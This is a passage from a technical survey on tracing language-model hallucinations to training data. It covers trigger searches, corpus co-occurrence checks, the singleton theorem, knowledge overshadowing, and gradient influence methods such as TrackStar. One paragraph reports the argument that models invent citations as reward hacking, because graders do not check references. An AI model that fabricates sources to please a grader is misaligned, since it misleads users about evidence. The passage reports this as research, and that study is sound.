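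One way to compare the tasks fairly would be to apply the strictest test to all of them. For a package, that test would require a document that presents the name as something a reader can install. A tutorial telling readers to install a nonexistent package would pass, but a local import of `my_class` would not. The match rates for packages would almost certainly fall, though nobody knows by how much.

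The choice of corpora also limits what the study can show. HALOGEN tested two RedPajama-INCITE models, which have a matched corpus that WIMBD had already indexed. Together, the models invented 195 imports and accepted about 1,700 impossible meetings, but Ravichander and colleagues did not trace these errors. Tracing them would have given the study three models with matched corpora instead of one.

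RedPajama would also have been a better proxy for Llama's training data than C4, since it is much larger and imitates the data of the first LLaMA. According to Soldaini and colleagues, C4 comes from a crawl made in April 2019. It therefore has none of the tutorials or forum posts from the years just before Llama-2 and Llama-3 came out in 2023 and 2024. As a result, match rates against C4 probably understate how many names occur somewhere in the Llama models' training data.

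Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed training data limits the accuracy of their results. They also point out that their searches would miss facts that a corpus implies but doesn't state. They leave it to later work to test whether removing particular documents would change a model's errors.

### Citations, scored but not traced

HALOGEN also has 1,780 prompts that ask for scientific references supporting a false claim, such as that chloroquine can cure the coronavirus. A program looked up each title in Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers. Among responses that gave references, it found no match for an average of 33 percent of the titles per response for GPT-4 and 78 percent for Mistral 7B. The check can flag real sources that are not papers. For instance, one of HALOGEN's examples of a hallucination cites a World Health Organization web page of questions and answers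 about COVID-19. The program does not check author names, so a real title with the wrong names would pass.

The researchers did not trace these titles to a corpus, although titles are long and distinctive, which makes them easier to search for than most claims. OLMo alone produced 2,753 titles without a match, and Dolma, the corpus paired with it, includes millions of scientific papers. If one of those titles appeared in a paper's reference list, the model might have repeated another author's mistake.

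Other studies suggest that most fake references do not have such a source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave inconsistent authors for references they had made up, but accurate authors for real ones. A model that had memorized a fake reference from a document would probably give the same authors each time.

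Missing knowledge may not be the only cause of fake references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that post-training may encourage them, because a grader who doesn't check references can't tell fake ones from real ones. It cites error rates of 17 to 33 percent for commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before answering. If this explanation is right, a model might invent a reference even when its training data contains a suitable paper. A corpus search could show that the data contained the paper, but not why the model failed to cite it.

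Fake references also expose a weakness in the three categories, because the verdict can depend on which part of the reference the researcher looks up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. The invented ones often combined real authors with nonexistent titles. In those cases, a search for the authors would find many documents, but a search for the title would find none.

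## False claims assembled from true text

A model can make a false claim even if every statement in its training data is true. Suppose one page reports that Edda Varnholt exhibited her maps in Bergen, and thousands of others give Bergen as the birthplace of other Norwegians. A model trained on these pages may combine them and wrongly answer that Varnholt was born in Bergen. A search of the training data for that claim would find nothing, although every part of it came from those pages.

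### Associations between a prompt and a wrong answer

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, attribute such errors to associations between parts of the prompt and parts of the answer. In one example, OLMo-7B had to complete a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo would have been correct, but the model wrote Elton John, who is English. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made the model even more likely to answer Elton John. That sentence is no evidence for Elton John, but he wrote songs for the film, so many accurate pages mention the two together.

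The researchers call the part of the prompt that sets off the error a trigger. Its tokens must appear in the prompt in the same order, but other tokens may stand between them. The association score compares how often an answer appears with and without regard to the trigger:

score = ln [ P(answer in output, given trigger in prompt) / P(answer in output) ]

The probabilities are averages over all the prompts that people might write. Suppose, for illustration, that "Elton John" appears in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, but in 1 of every 50 when the prompt contains "Lion King". The ratio is 20, so the score is ln 20, or about 3.0. A score of zero means the trigger makes no difference, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely.

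If the triggers in a prompt are independent, you can add their scores. If "successful singer" makes Elton John five times as likely (a score of 1.6), the two triggers together score 4.6, which multiplies his chances by 100, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The model makes an error when the wrong name becomes more probable than the right one. Treating triggers as independent is a simplification. "Lion" and "King", for example, usually appear together, so scoring them separately would count the same evidence twice.

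The scores also distinguish confident errors from guesses. If the wrong answer has a much stronger association than the right one, the model will give it repeatedly. If both associations are weak, as they tend to be for rare facts, the answer depends mostly on randomness in text generation.

### Searching for the trigger

Someone who starts from a false answer doesn't know which words of the prompt set it off, and a prompt of even 30 tokens has about a billion possible subsets. Sun and colleagues therefore search step by step:

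1. They make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. "Raymond" might become "Robert", and "born" might become "died" or "founded". They run the model on each variant.
2. For each token of the original prompt, they calculate how much more often the false answer appears when the variant keeps that token.
3. They keep the 20 best candidates, try adding every other token to each, and again keep the best 20. They repeat this step until the score stops improving or the trigger reaches a set length.

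Keeping 20 candidates instead of one helps the search find combinations whose parts have little effect alone.

To test a trigger, they kept its tokens, replaced the rest of the prompt, and checked whether the model gave the same false answer. They used four kinds of replacement, ranging from random tokens to sentences written by another language model. The prompts came from HALOGEN, the benchmark from the previous section. Triggers half as long as the prompt reproduced OLMo-7B's errors 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for words picked by the best existing method of finding important words. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the figures were 46.5 and 19.8 percent.

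In one of their examples, they gave GPT-4o a link to a paper on a preprint server and asked for a summary. The model instead described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous 2014 paper about training neural networks. Pieces of the link, including the digits "141" from the requested paper's number, triggered this error. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the rest of the prompt was replaced with gibberish or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. The Adam paper's own number also begins with 141, so every correct link to it would strengthen the association between those digits and the paper.

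### Comparing triggers with Dolma

Sun and colleagues then checked whether OLMo-7B's associations matched its training data. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the Dolma documents containing it also contain the false answer. The correlation between this share and how often the trigger reproduced the error was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Squaring it gives 0.52, so the share accounts for about half of the variation in how often triggers reproduce the error.

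That is a strong result for a simple count, but weaker evidence about causes. Reproduction rates ranged from 17 percent for biographies to 76 percent for numerical questions. If co-occurrence rates also differ by task, some of the correlation may come from differences between tasks rather than between individual triggers. The documents are also up to 4,096 tokens long, so a trigger made of common tokens can appear in one by chance.

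The count also doesn't reflect what the documents say. A page that correctly credits Elton John with the songs in *The Lion King* counts as much as a page that wrongly gives his birthplace as New York. The correlation therefore can't show whether the errors came from true text or false text.

### Experiments with error-free text

Researchers can rule out false text by writing the training data themselves. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. They varied how strongly surnames were linked to attributes. At a strength of 0.9, the surname determined the attribute 90 percent of the time, and they chose it at random otherwise. They trained small models on biographies of 10,000 of these people, none of which contained false statements.

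They also taught the models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training data. The stronger the link between surnames and attributes, the less often the models did so, and they instead confidently gave the answer that fitted the surname. The models also recalled fewer facts about the people they had been trained on. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion weights did not help. In the same way, a model could give Bergen as Varnholt's birthplace just because many people with similar surnames come from there.

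The effect also seems to occur in commercial models. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three other models questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, they divided the number of articles that mention both the question's names and the model's answer by the number that mention either. When this overlap was higher, the models gave higher confidence ratings and more consistent answers over ten attempts, even if the answers were wrong. Asking a model the same question several times is therefore a poor way to catch these errors.

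Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested how the frequency of a true fact affects a model's answer. In one prompt, they asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that the model links the record label more strongly with Clapton, although both men are associated with it.

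To test this explanation, they invented 50 pairs of people who had several facts in common. They gave three existing models extra training on text that mentioned one of the shared facts more often for one person than for the other, and they varied the size of this gap. The larger the gap, the more the models favored the person mentioned more often with that fact. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2, but all three models showed it. This is better evidence of cause than the Dolma correlation, though only for extra training that changed the last four layers of each model.

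Strong associations also underlie correct answers. In a separate test with questions about scientists, Tong and colleagues measured how much more often a model mentioned a keyword when describing one candidate than when describing the other. The gap averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model got wrong and 32 for questions it got right. An association causes an error only when it outweighs the other evidence in the prompt, so finding a strong one doesn't show that the answer is false.

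### Names that never occur together

QuCo-RAG, the system that looks up information when two names never occur together in the OLMo 2 corpus, provides a rough count of how many false claims could have a source in that corpus. Min and colleagues took 200 of OLMo 2 7B's wrong answers from each of two question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model, identified 385 false sentences in these answers. The researchers then checked whether the names in each false sentence occur within 1,000 tokens of each other anywhere in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus.

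| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: a pair of names never occurs together | 95 | 95 | 190 (49%) |
| Missed: names occur together, but the relation is wrong | 60 | 63 | 123 (32%) |
| Missed for other reasons | 28 | 44 | 72 (19%) |
| All false sentences | 183 | 202 | 385 |

For about half the sentences, the missing pairs are evidence against repetition. They do not show whether the corpus contains the correct fact, so these errors could be misrecalls or fabrications.

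The 123 sentences with a wrong relation look most like claims assembled from true text. If the corpus has a page about Varnholt's exhibition in Bergen, "Varnholt was born in Bergen" would belong in this group. But the group would also include a false claim the model copied from a page, because the check ignores how the page relates the two names.

Min and colleagues therefore added a stricter search for cases where the two names did occur together. They looked for the full phrase formed by the first name, the relation and the second name. This flagged another 115 sentences, bringing the total to 305, or 79 percent.

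The 79 percent of false claims with no exact match were not necessarily new, because the corpus may word a claim differently. True sentences can lack an exact match for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues searched RedPajama's 1.3 trillion tokens for every run of four and five tokens in ordinary quiz questions. In NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, 21 percent of the four-token runs and 44 percent of the five-token runs did not occur in RedPajama, including plain phrases such as "asked king to send him". A phrase with two full names and a relation is usually longer than five tokens, so many true claims would also have no exact match.

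The stricter search also increased the number of lookups by 51 percent on one set of questions and 39 percent on the other, while the share of correct answers rose by only 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points. True sentences probably triggered some of the extra lookups, but the error analysis covered only false ones. Running the same search on a few hundred true sentences would give a rate for comparison. If 60 percent of those also had no exact match, a figure of 79 percent for false sentences would be weak evidence about novelty.

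The 49 percent figure may also be too high, though probably by less, because the search misses aliases and covers only the pretraining data. The 79 percent figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these errors that were new. The sample also comes from difficult questions, many of them about obscure films and people.

QuCo-RAG also uses counts from the OLMo 2 corpus to decide when closed models should look something up. On 2WikiMultihopQA, this raised GPT-4.1's share of correct answers from 54.7 to 64.6 percent and GPT-5-chat's from 50.1 to 59.7. Part of the gain comes from searching at all, since a single search before answering brought GPT-4.1 to 60.0 percent, though GPT-5-chat to only 51.0. These results do not show where the closed models' errors came from.

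### Why word counts alone are a weak signal

Checking a pair of names is more informative than measuring how familiar the words are. Zhang and colleagues tested word familiarity on RedPajama-INCITE models with 3 and 7 billion weights. They counted how often word sequences from the questions and the models' answers appeared in the training corpus, then tested whether the counts predicted which answers were wrong.

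They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly answered question has a higher count than a randomly chosen wrongly answered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the counts separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

On general knowledge questions, the model was slightly more likely to answer correctly when the wording was familiar. Counts of the word sequences in the question had an AUROC of about 0.6, meaning that a random correctly answered question would have a higher count than a random incorrectly answered one about six times in ten. The probability the model assigned to its answer predicted correctness better. Adding counts to that probability helped only a little on TriviaQA, another set of quiz questions. It helped more on NQ-Open, where the model's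 probabilities were less reliable, but the results there varied considerably between runs.

Among less common answers, those with higher counts were more often correct, but very common answers were often wrong. This may be because common names displace rare ones, as the association account would predict. But some of these answers were formatting errors. Asked when builders finished the Tower of London, a model replied "Q:", the label that introduced each question in the prompt. This string is extremely common in web text, but producing it here isn't evidence of how models confuse facts.

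These weak results are compatible with the correlation of 0.72 in Dolma. Sun and colleagues started with known errors and measured the link between a specific trigger and a specific wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how common the words were overall and tried to predict whether an error would occur. "Bergen" is a common word whether or not it is the right birthplace, so its count can't be used to tell whether the answer is wrong.

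### Rare facts and the birthday problem

Other errors arise without a misleading association. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because nothing else about a person reveals it. A model can learn that Norwegian biographies often mention Bergen, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns in text. Kalai and colleagues prove that training on arbitrary facts leads to errors even if the training text has none. Their proof depends on the number of singletons, their term for facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

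The reasoning uses an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning the corpus gives that person's birthday only once. By Turing's estimate, the next statement from the same source has about a 20 percent chance of being about someone new. Pretraining teaches a model to produce text like that source, so the model will also give birthdays for people it knows nothing about. A guess at one of those dates is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the expected error rate is about 20 percent, the same as the share of singletons.

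The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share of singletons among them, and W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how much of the model's own text and how much of the training text consists of statements the model gives a high probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to keep this difference small.

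With 100 million birthday statements and 20 percent singletons, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model would be wrong at least 18 percent of the time, less δ. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum falls to less than 8 percent. The theorem's guarantee is weaker for a smaller corpus, which doesn't imply that the model would make fewer errors.

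The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many birthdays the corpus lacks. The singletons themselves do not cause these errors, since the theorem holds even for a model that perfectly remembers every birthday it has seen, including the ones it saw once. A real model will also forget some facts it saw once, which would add to the errors.

A model can avoid this limit by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving no points for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only improve the score. Their theorem assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text, so users who mostly ask about obscure cartographers would see more errors than it suggests.

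OLMo 2 7B did worse on rare subjects, as Kandpal and colleagues had found for other models. Min and colleagues grouped 1,000 questions by how often the names in them occur in the corpus. Without looking anything up, the model answered about 12 percent correctly when the names occurred 50 times or fewer on average, and about 25 percent when they were more common. It got 13 percent right even when the names never occurred, perhaps because some questions ask which of two films came out first, and a guess can be right. Accuracy was hardly higher for names with several thousand occurrences than for names with about a hundred, so something besides rarity must cause many of the remaining errors.

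### Common facts that displace rare ones

A model may also fail to recall a rare fact in its corpus because a similar fact is far more common. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that states 1,000 times that Brand A's shoes are red and once that Brand B's shoes are blue. A model that ignores the brand and always predicts "red" will be right 1,000 times out of 1,001. Training does very little to correct this one error, so the model may also answer "red" for Brand B.

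This differs from the birthday problem because the correct fact is in the corpus and the wrong answer is predictable. A model that confused shoe colors would keep answering "red", while DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time.

*PretrainRL* gives a real example, the question "What is Yungay the capital of?" The correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among a model's 50 most probable answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the model retained some memory of it. This is weak evidence, because the model gave that answer a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³, effectively zero, and a model could produce the name by adding "Province" to a word in the question.

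Their training experiment is more persuasive. They collected the wrong answers that a model gave most often to each type of question, then trained the model to make these less probable and the correct answers more probable. This raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 on PopQA questions from 13 to 38 percent, while training on the correct answers alone raised it to 30 percent. The additional 8 points suggest that common wrong answers had been keeping the model from giving correct ones.

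The experiment can't show that those answers were common in the training data, because Qwen's developers have not released it. The researchers inferred this from the model's output. They also appear to have tested the models on the same facts they had just taught them, so the scores measure how well each method helps a model memorize facts, not whether it reduces errors about other facts.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, link a model's errors to the frequency of patterns in its training data. They trained models from scratch on artificial data in which one pattern was between 2 and 100 times as common as a similar one. They measured how often the model completed the rare pattern with the ending of the common one, relative to how often it completed the common one correctly. This relative error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the imbalance,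 so an increase from 2:1 to 10:1 raised it by about as much as an increase from 10:1 to 50:1.

Errors were also more common when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the sentence. In the researchers' example, an existing model answered a request for a famous singer in North Korea with Kim Jong Un, as if the request had not included the word "singer". They also checked OLMo against its training data, Dolma, and found that frequent knowledge tended to displace rarer knowledge there too.

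Larger models made more of these errors in the artificial data, but in *PretrainRL* the untreated Qwen3 models got better at PopQA with size, from 13 percent at 4 billion weights to 19 percent at 14 billion. These results can both be true, because a larger model may learn more rare facts overall and still be more likely to substitute a common answer when two patterns are nearly identical.

### What each account predicts a trace will find

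These accounts make different predictions about the training data and about what happens when someone asks the same question repeatedly.

| Explanation of the error | Is the correct fact in the corpus? | Is the false claim in the corpus? | Predicted origin | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading association | often, but not necessarily | no | misrecall, or fabrication if the fact is missing | usually the same |
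| An arbitrary fact the model never saw | no | no | fabrication | scattered |
| A common fact displaces a rare one | yes, but rarely | no | misrecall | usually the same |
| The model learned an error from the corpus | possibly | yes | repetition, sometimes with misrecall | usually the same |

Kalai and colleagues treat the last row as a separate cause because their theorem assumes error-free text. Real corpora contain errors, and models repeat some of them. If QuCo-RAG's check finds that two names never occur together, that is evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other three is right. To determine that, a researcher also has to search for the correct fact.

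It is easy to mistake association for repetition when tracing a false claim. The misleading association forms because the trigger and the wrong answer often appear together in the corpus. A test that counts any document containing both as a source, like the one HALOGEN used for impossible meetings, would therefore classify the false claim that Elton John was born in New York as a repetition. Reading the documents would show that they are about *The Lion King*.

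Changing the question can also help to separate the explanations. If a model gives Bergen as Varnholt's birthplace, a researcher could replace her surname with one from another region, or leave out the word "Norwegian". If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on the surname or the nationality. If the model gives Bergen only for Varnholt, the researcher has more reason to look for a page that makes the claim. This test identifies which words in the prompt affect the answer, but not which training documents gave them that effect.

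## Gradient methods that estimate which documents influenced a false answer

A text search can find a page that gives Varnholt's birthplace as Bergen, but it can't show whether the page affected the model. The direct test is to retrain the model without the page, which takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate page. Gradient methods estimate the effect from the existing model's weights. They rank training documents by how much they estimate each one raised the probability of a given answer. Researchers call the top-ranked documents *proponents*.

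### Gradients and the influence formula

Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, so a more probable text has a lower loss. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

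Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of the loss is (2, −1) for the answer "Bergen" and (3, 0) for document A. With a step size of 0.01, training on document A lowers the first weight by 0.03, which lowers the loss for "Bergen" by 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. The probability of "Bergen" therefore rises by about 6 percent, for example from 20 percent to 21.2 percent.

A quicker way to get the same 0.06 is to multiply the two gradients number by number, add the results, and multiply the sum by the step size. The sum, 2 × 3 + (−1) × 0 = 6, is called the dot product. A positive dot product means that training on the document makes the answer more likely, and a negative one means that it makes the answer less likely.

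The dot product estimates the effect of one more training step. Removing a document and retraining is different, because all the other documents still pull on the weights. If the loss on the whole corpus rises steeply when a weight moves, the other documents hold that weight in place, and removing one document barely shifts it. The Hessian, H, is a table of numbers that describes this curvature. The influence formula divides by it, in the sense that matrices allow:

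influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is the gradient. The table shows the result when the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

| Document | Gradient | Dot product with (2, −1) | Influence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | (−1, −2) | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | (0, −4) | 4 | 4 |

Document A had the largest dot product, but it affects only the weight that the other documents strongly constrain, so it drops to last place.

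According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted this formula from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Nobody can apply it directly to a large language model. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and take about 256 million terabytes to store. The uncompressed gradients of 365 million documents would take another 12 million terabytes.

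The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change in the weights could lower the loss, but developers usually stop training language models earlier. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the effect of leaving out one document is itself an unreliable target for these estimates, because it varies from one training run to the next and can miss the effect of a group of documents. If ten pages say that Varnholt was born in Bergen, leaving out any one of them might not change the model's answer, even if leaving out all ten would.

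### Cheaper approximations

Later methods differ mainly in how they simplify the Hessian. TracIn (2020) omits the Hessian entirely. The method computes the dot product on several copies of the model saved during training, multiplies each product by the step size at that point, and adds up the results.

In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tested such methods on a task called fact tracing. They fine-tuned a model on sentences stating facts it did not know, then checked whether a method ranked those sentences first for the matching questions. BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses to sort documents, did better than TracIn.

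TRAK (2023) compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. Also in 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with billions of weights, using EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's Hessian with much smaller matrices. They found that the documents ranked most influential often resembled the query more in surface features than in meaning. They tested few outputs and searched only a small part of the pretraining data.

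### How TrackStar scores a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed that restriction. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on the English part of C4, going through its 160 billion tokens twice, so C4 is a matched corpus for this model. Their method, TrackStar, then scored all 365 million documents for thousands of questions. It processes each document in five steps:

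1. Compute the gradient for every weight except those that represent individual tokens. For a question, use only the tokens of the answer.
2. Divide each number by its typical size, which the training algorithm had already recorded. Otherwise a few weights with habitually large gradients would dominate the score.
3. Compress the billions of numbers to 65,536 by multiplying them by random matrices. This roughly preserves the dot products.
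4. Correct for curvature, using a matrix that records how the compressed numbers vary together. Part of this matrix comes from the test questions themselves, which tones down whatever they all share, such as the wording "was born in the city of".
5. Scale the list to length 1.

As a formula, with V for the typical squared sizes in step 2, P for the random compression and R for the matrix in step 4, the first four steps give

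G = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V)

and the score is the dot product of the document's G and the question's G after scaling both to length 1. It lies between −1 and 1.

Long documents have large gradients because they contain many tokens. Without the scaling in the last step, they would dominate the top of the ranking regardless of their topic.

The researchers compute each document's list once and reuse it for every question. The index takes 87 terabytes. Infini-gram, at seven bytes per token, would need about 1.1 terabytes for the same text. At TrackStar's size per document, an index of the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take about 760 terabytes, and building it would also require computing the gradients.

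### Documents that state a fact and documents that raise its probability

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They evaluated the documents each method retrieved for the correct answer in two ways.

The researchers evaluated the retrieved documents in two ways. They had another language model judge whether each document entails the fact, and they used what they call a *tail-patch* test to measure whether the document moves the model toward the answer. In this test, they trained the finished model for a single step on one retrieved document and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. They averaged the change over the top ten documents for each fact. A score of 2.11 percent means a rise of 2.11 percentage points, for example from 20 to 22.11 percent.

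| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of the first entailing document | Facts with an entailing document in the top ten | Tail-patch rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko (embedding search) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar without steps 4 and 5 | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| TrackStar without step 4 | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

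BM25 is about twice as good as TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's documents raises the answer's probability two and a half times as much. The best evidence for this gap is a smaller test with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where existing annotations show which sentences state each fact. A training step on the sentences that state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.90 for a step on the sentences TrackStar chose. BM25's weaker effect therefore doesn't come from retrieving the wrong documents.

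Some of TrackStar's top-ranked documents have a plausible link to the answer. For the answer that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top document was about Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw, which reinforces the pattern that places often share names with people. For Alemayehu Shumye, an Ethiopian who died in Addis Ababa, the top document was about a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. Such a page may help the model guess a city from a name. Other top-ranked documents are noise. For Cadillac's founding in Detroit, the top document was a podcast listing about the film *Happy Gilmore*.

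The tail-patch test is limited as evidence that a document caused an answer. It favors gradient methods such as TrackStar, which picks documents whose gradients point the same way as the answer's, because the test then moves the weights along the document's gradient. A high score still isn't automatic, as the 0.04 in the table shows. The test also measures the effect of training a finished model on a document once more. The model had already trained on every document twice over 187,000 steps, so if it learned a fact from a page early on, training on that page again may have little effect.

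The gap between the two measures narrows as models improve. TrackStar's top documents stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had trained for longer, though even for the 8-billion-parameter model they often did not.

### The proponents of 1,592 wrong answers

The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong. For each one, Chang and colleagues retrieved the proponents of the answer the model gave. At least one of the top ten documents entailed that answer for 28.5 percent of these facts, or about 450.

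A large number of these answers were correct, so the model copied fewer errors from the corpus than it appears. For the prompt "Ricky Gervais works as:", the expected answer was "comedian" and the model wrote "actor". The first document TrackStar returned was a blog post by a fan who calls Gervais a "brilliant British actor, director and writer" and, a sentence later, a comedian. Both answers are true, but the dataset lists only one.

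In the second example, the prompt asked which country Victoria Park is in. The dataset listed Australia as the correct answer, and the model answered the United Kingdom. The first document TrackStar returned described the Victoria Park in London's East End. Both countries have parks of that name, so the question has no single right answer. A prompt about a place called only "City" was even more ambiguous. The listed answer was Finland, but a page about Many, a town in Louisiana, supported the model's answer of "United States".

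Before releasing the wrong answers, the researchers removed by hand the clearly ambiguous prompts and the answers that didn't fit the format. This left 966 answers, about three-fifths of the total. They do not report how many of those had an entailing document.

The 28.5 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model repeated a falsehood, because acceptable answers raise it and missed sources lower it. TrackStar found an entailing document for only about half of the correct answers, so it probably missed many for the wrong ones too. The automatic judge may also have missed some. In a hand check, 11 percent of the passages it had marked as not entailing did entail the fact. The judge marked about 93 percent of the wrong answers' proponents as not entailing, so a similar error rate there would more than double the number of entailing documents. Running BM25 on the 966 remaining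 answers and reading the results would give a much better count of repeated falsehoods.

Most of the other proponents matched only part of a name or only one of the two entities. This fits the association account in the previous section, and Chang and colleagues likewise suggest that the model was often guessing from partial information. The connection can be crude. In one genuine error, the model answered that "Présent" is in English, when the expected answer was French. One of the top documents contains nothing about "Présent" but repeats many times that an entry is available only in English and a few other languages.

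### Comparing the false answer with the correct one

Many documents that make a false answer more likely also make the correct one more likely. A page about Norwegian mapmakers might raise the probability of both Bergen and Trondheim. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, therefore subtract one influence from the other:

contrast = influence on the false output − influence on the corrected output

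They estimate this difference by training copies of the model instead of multiplying gradients. They collect a few of the model's errors and write a corrected version of each. They then train one copy for a few steps on the corrected outputs and another on the false ones, and compare the two copies' losses on every training example. If the copy trained on corrected outputs predicts an example much worse than the other copy, that example probably encouraged the errors. They then train a classifier on the 500 most and 500 least suspicious examples, and use it to find more examples like the most suspicious ones.

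They tested the method on news summaries in which they had swapped names, for example changing "England have reached the quarter-finals" to "China have reached the quarter-finals". Given five of the model's errors for each kind of swap, the method ranked the altered summaries with an average precision of 93 percent, where 100 would mean that all of them came first. BM25 scored 13 percent and TracIn 3. Most of the improvement came from the subtraction. Without it, the score for one of the swaps, London to Belfast, fell from 96 to 18 percent.

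The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. A model trained on *New York Times* summaries generated its own summaries, 18.1 percent of which named people who did not appear in the article. These errors are unfaithful to the article but are not necessarily false claims.

| Training examples removed | Method | Summaries with such a name after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 18.1% |
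| 50,000 | TracIn | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | BM25 | 14.8% |
| 20,000 | contrastive | 11.9% |
| 50,000 | contrastive | 5.2% |
| 23,000 | direct check for unsupported names | 7.1% |

Estimating influence isn't always necessary. A script that checked the training summaries for unsupported names did nearly as well while removing fewer than half as many examples.

Later results for the contrastive method are much weaker. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated the name swaps with three chat models of about 7 billion weights. For the England and China swap on Llama 2, the contrastive method's AUROC was 0.59, barely above chance, compared with the 0.98 Ladhak and colleagues reported for a smaller model. BM25 scored 0.78, and the paper's new method, DDA, scored 0.93. DDA subtracts the model's influence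 scores from before fine-tuning and averages over copies saved during training. Wu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they also changed the models and the number of altered examples, so it isn't clear what caused the drop.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in training data, for instance by replacing Microsoft with Google. They traced only the false answers that a model gave consistently over five runs. For the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, comparing the directions of gradients placed 63 percent of the responsible examples in the top 50, while the keyword search method BM25 placed 31 percent there. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which requires no gradients, also placed 63 percent there. On the smaller Pythia model, gradients did better than internal representations, with 49 percent against 38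 percent.

These tests used small collections of fine-tuning data. Jiao and colleagues used 5,473 training examples, compared with TrackStar's 365 million documents. In Chang and colleagues' replication, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.40 when it chose among about 300 sentences per fact to 0.001 when it chose among 19.6 million. They attribute most of the drop to the way TRAK combines a document's tokens and to its lack of the fifth step.

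The contrastive method would also require a lot of computation on pretraining data. It builds no index that later questions could reuse, so both copies must process the whole corpus for each new kind of error. For TrackStar's model and corpus, that would take roughly a third of the computation used to train the model.

### Why a page that states the claim can rank low

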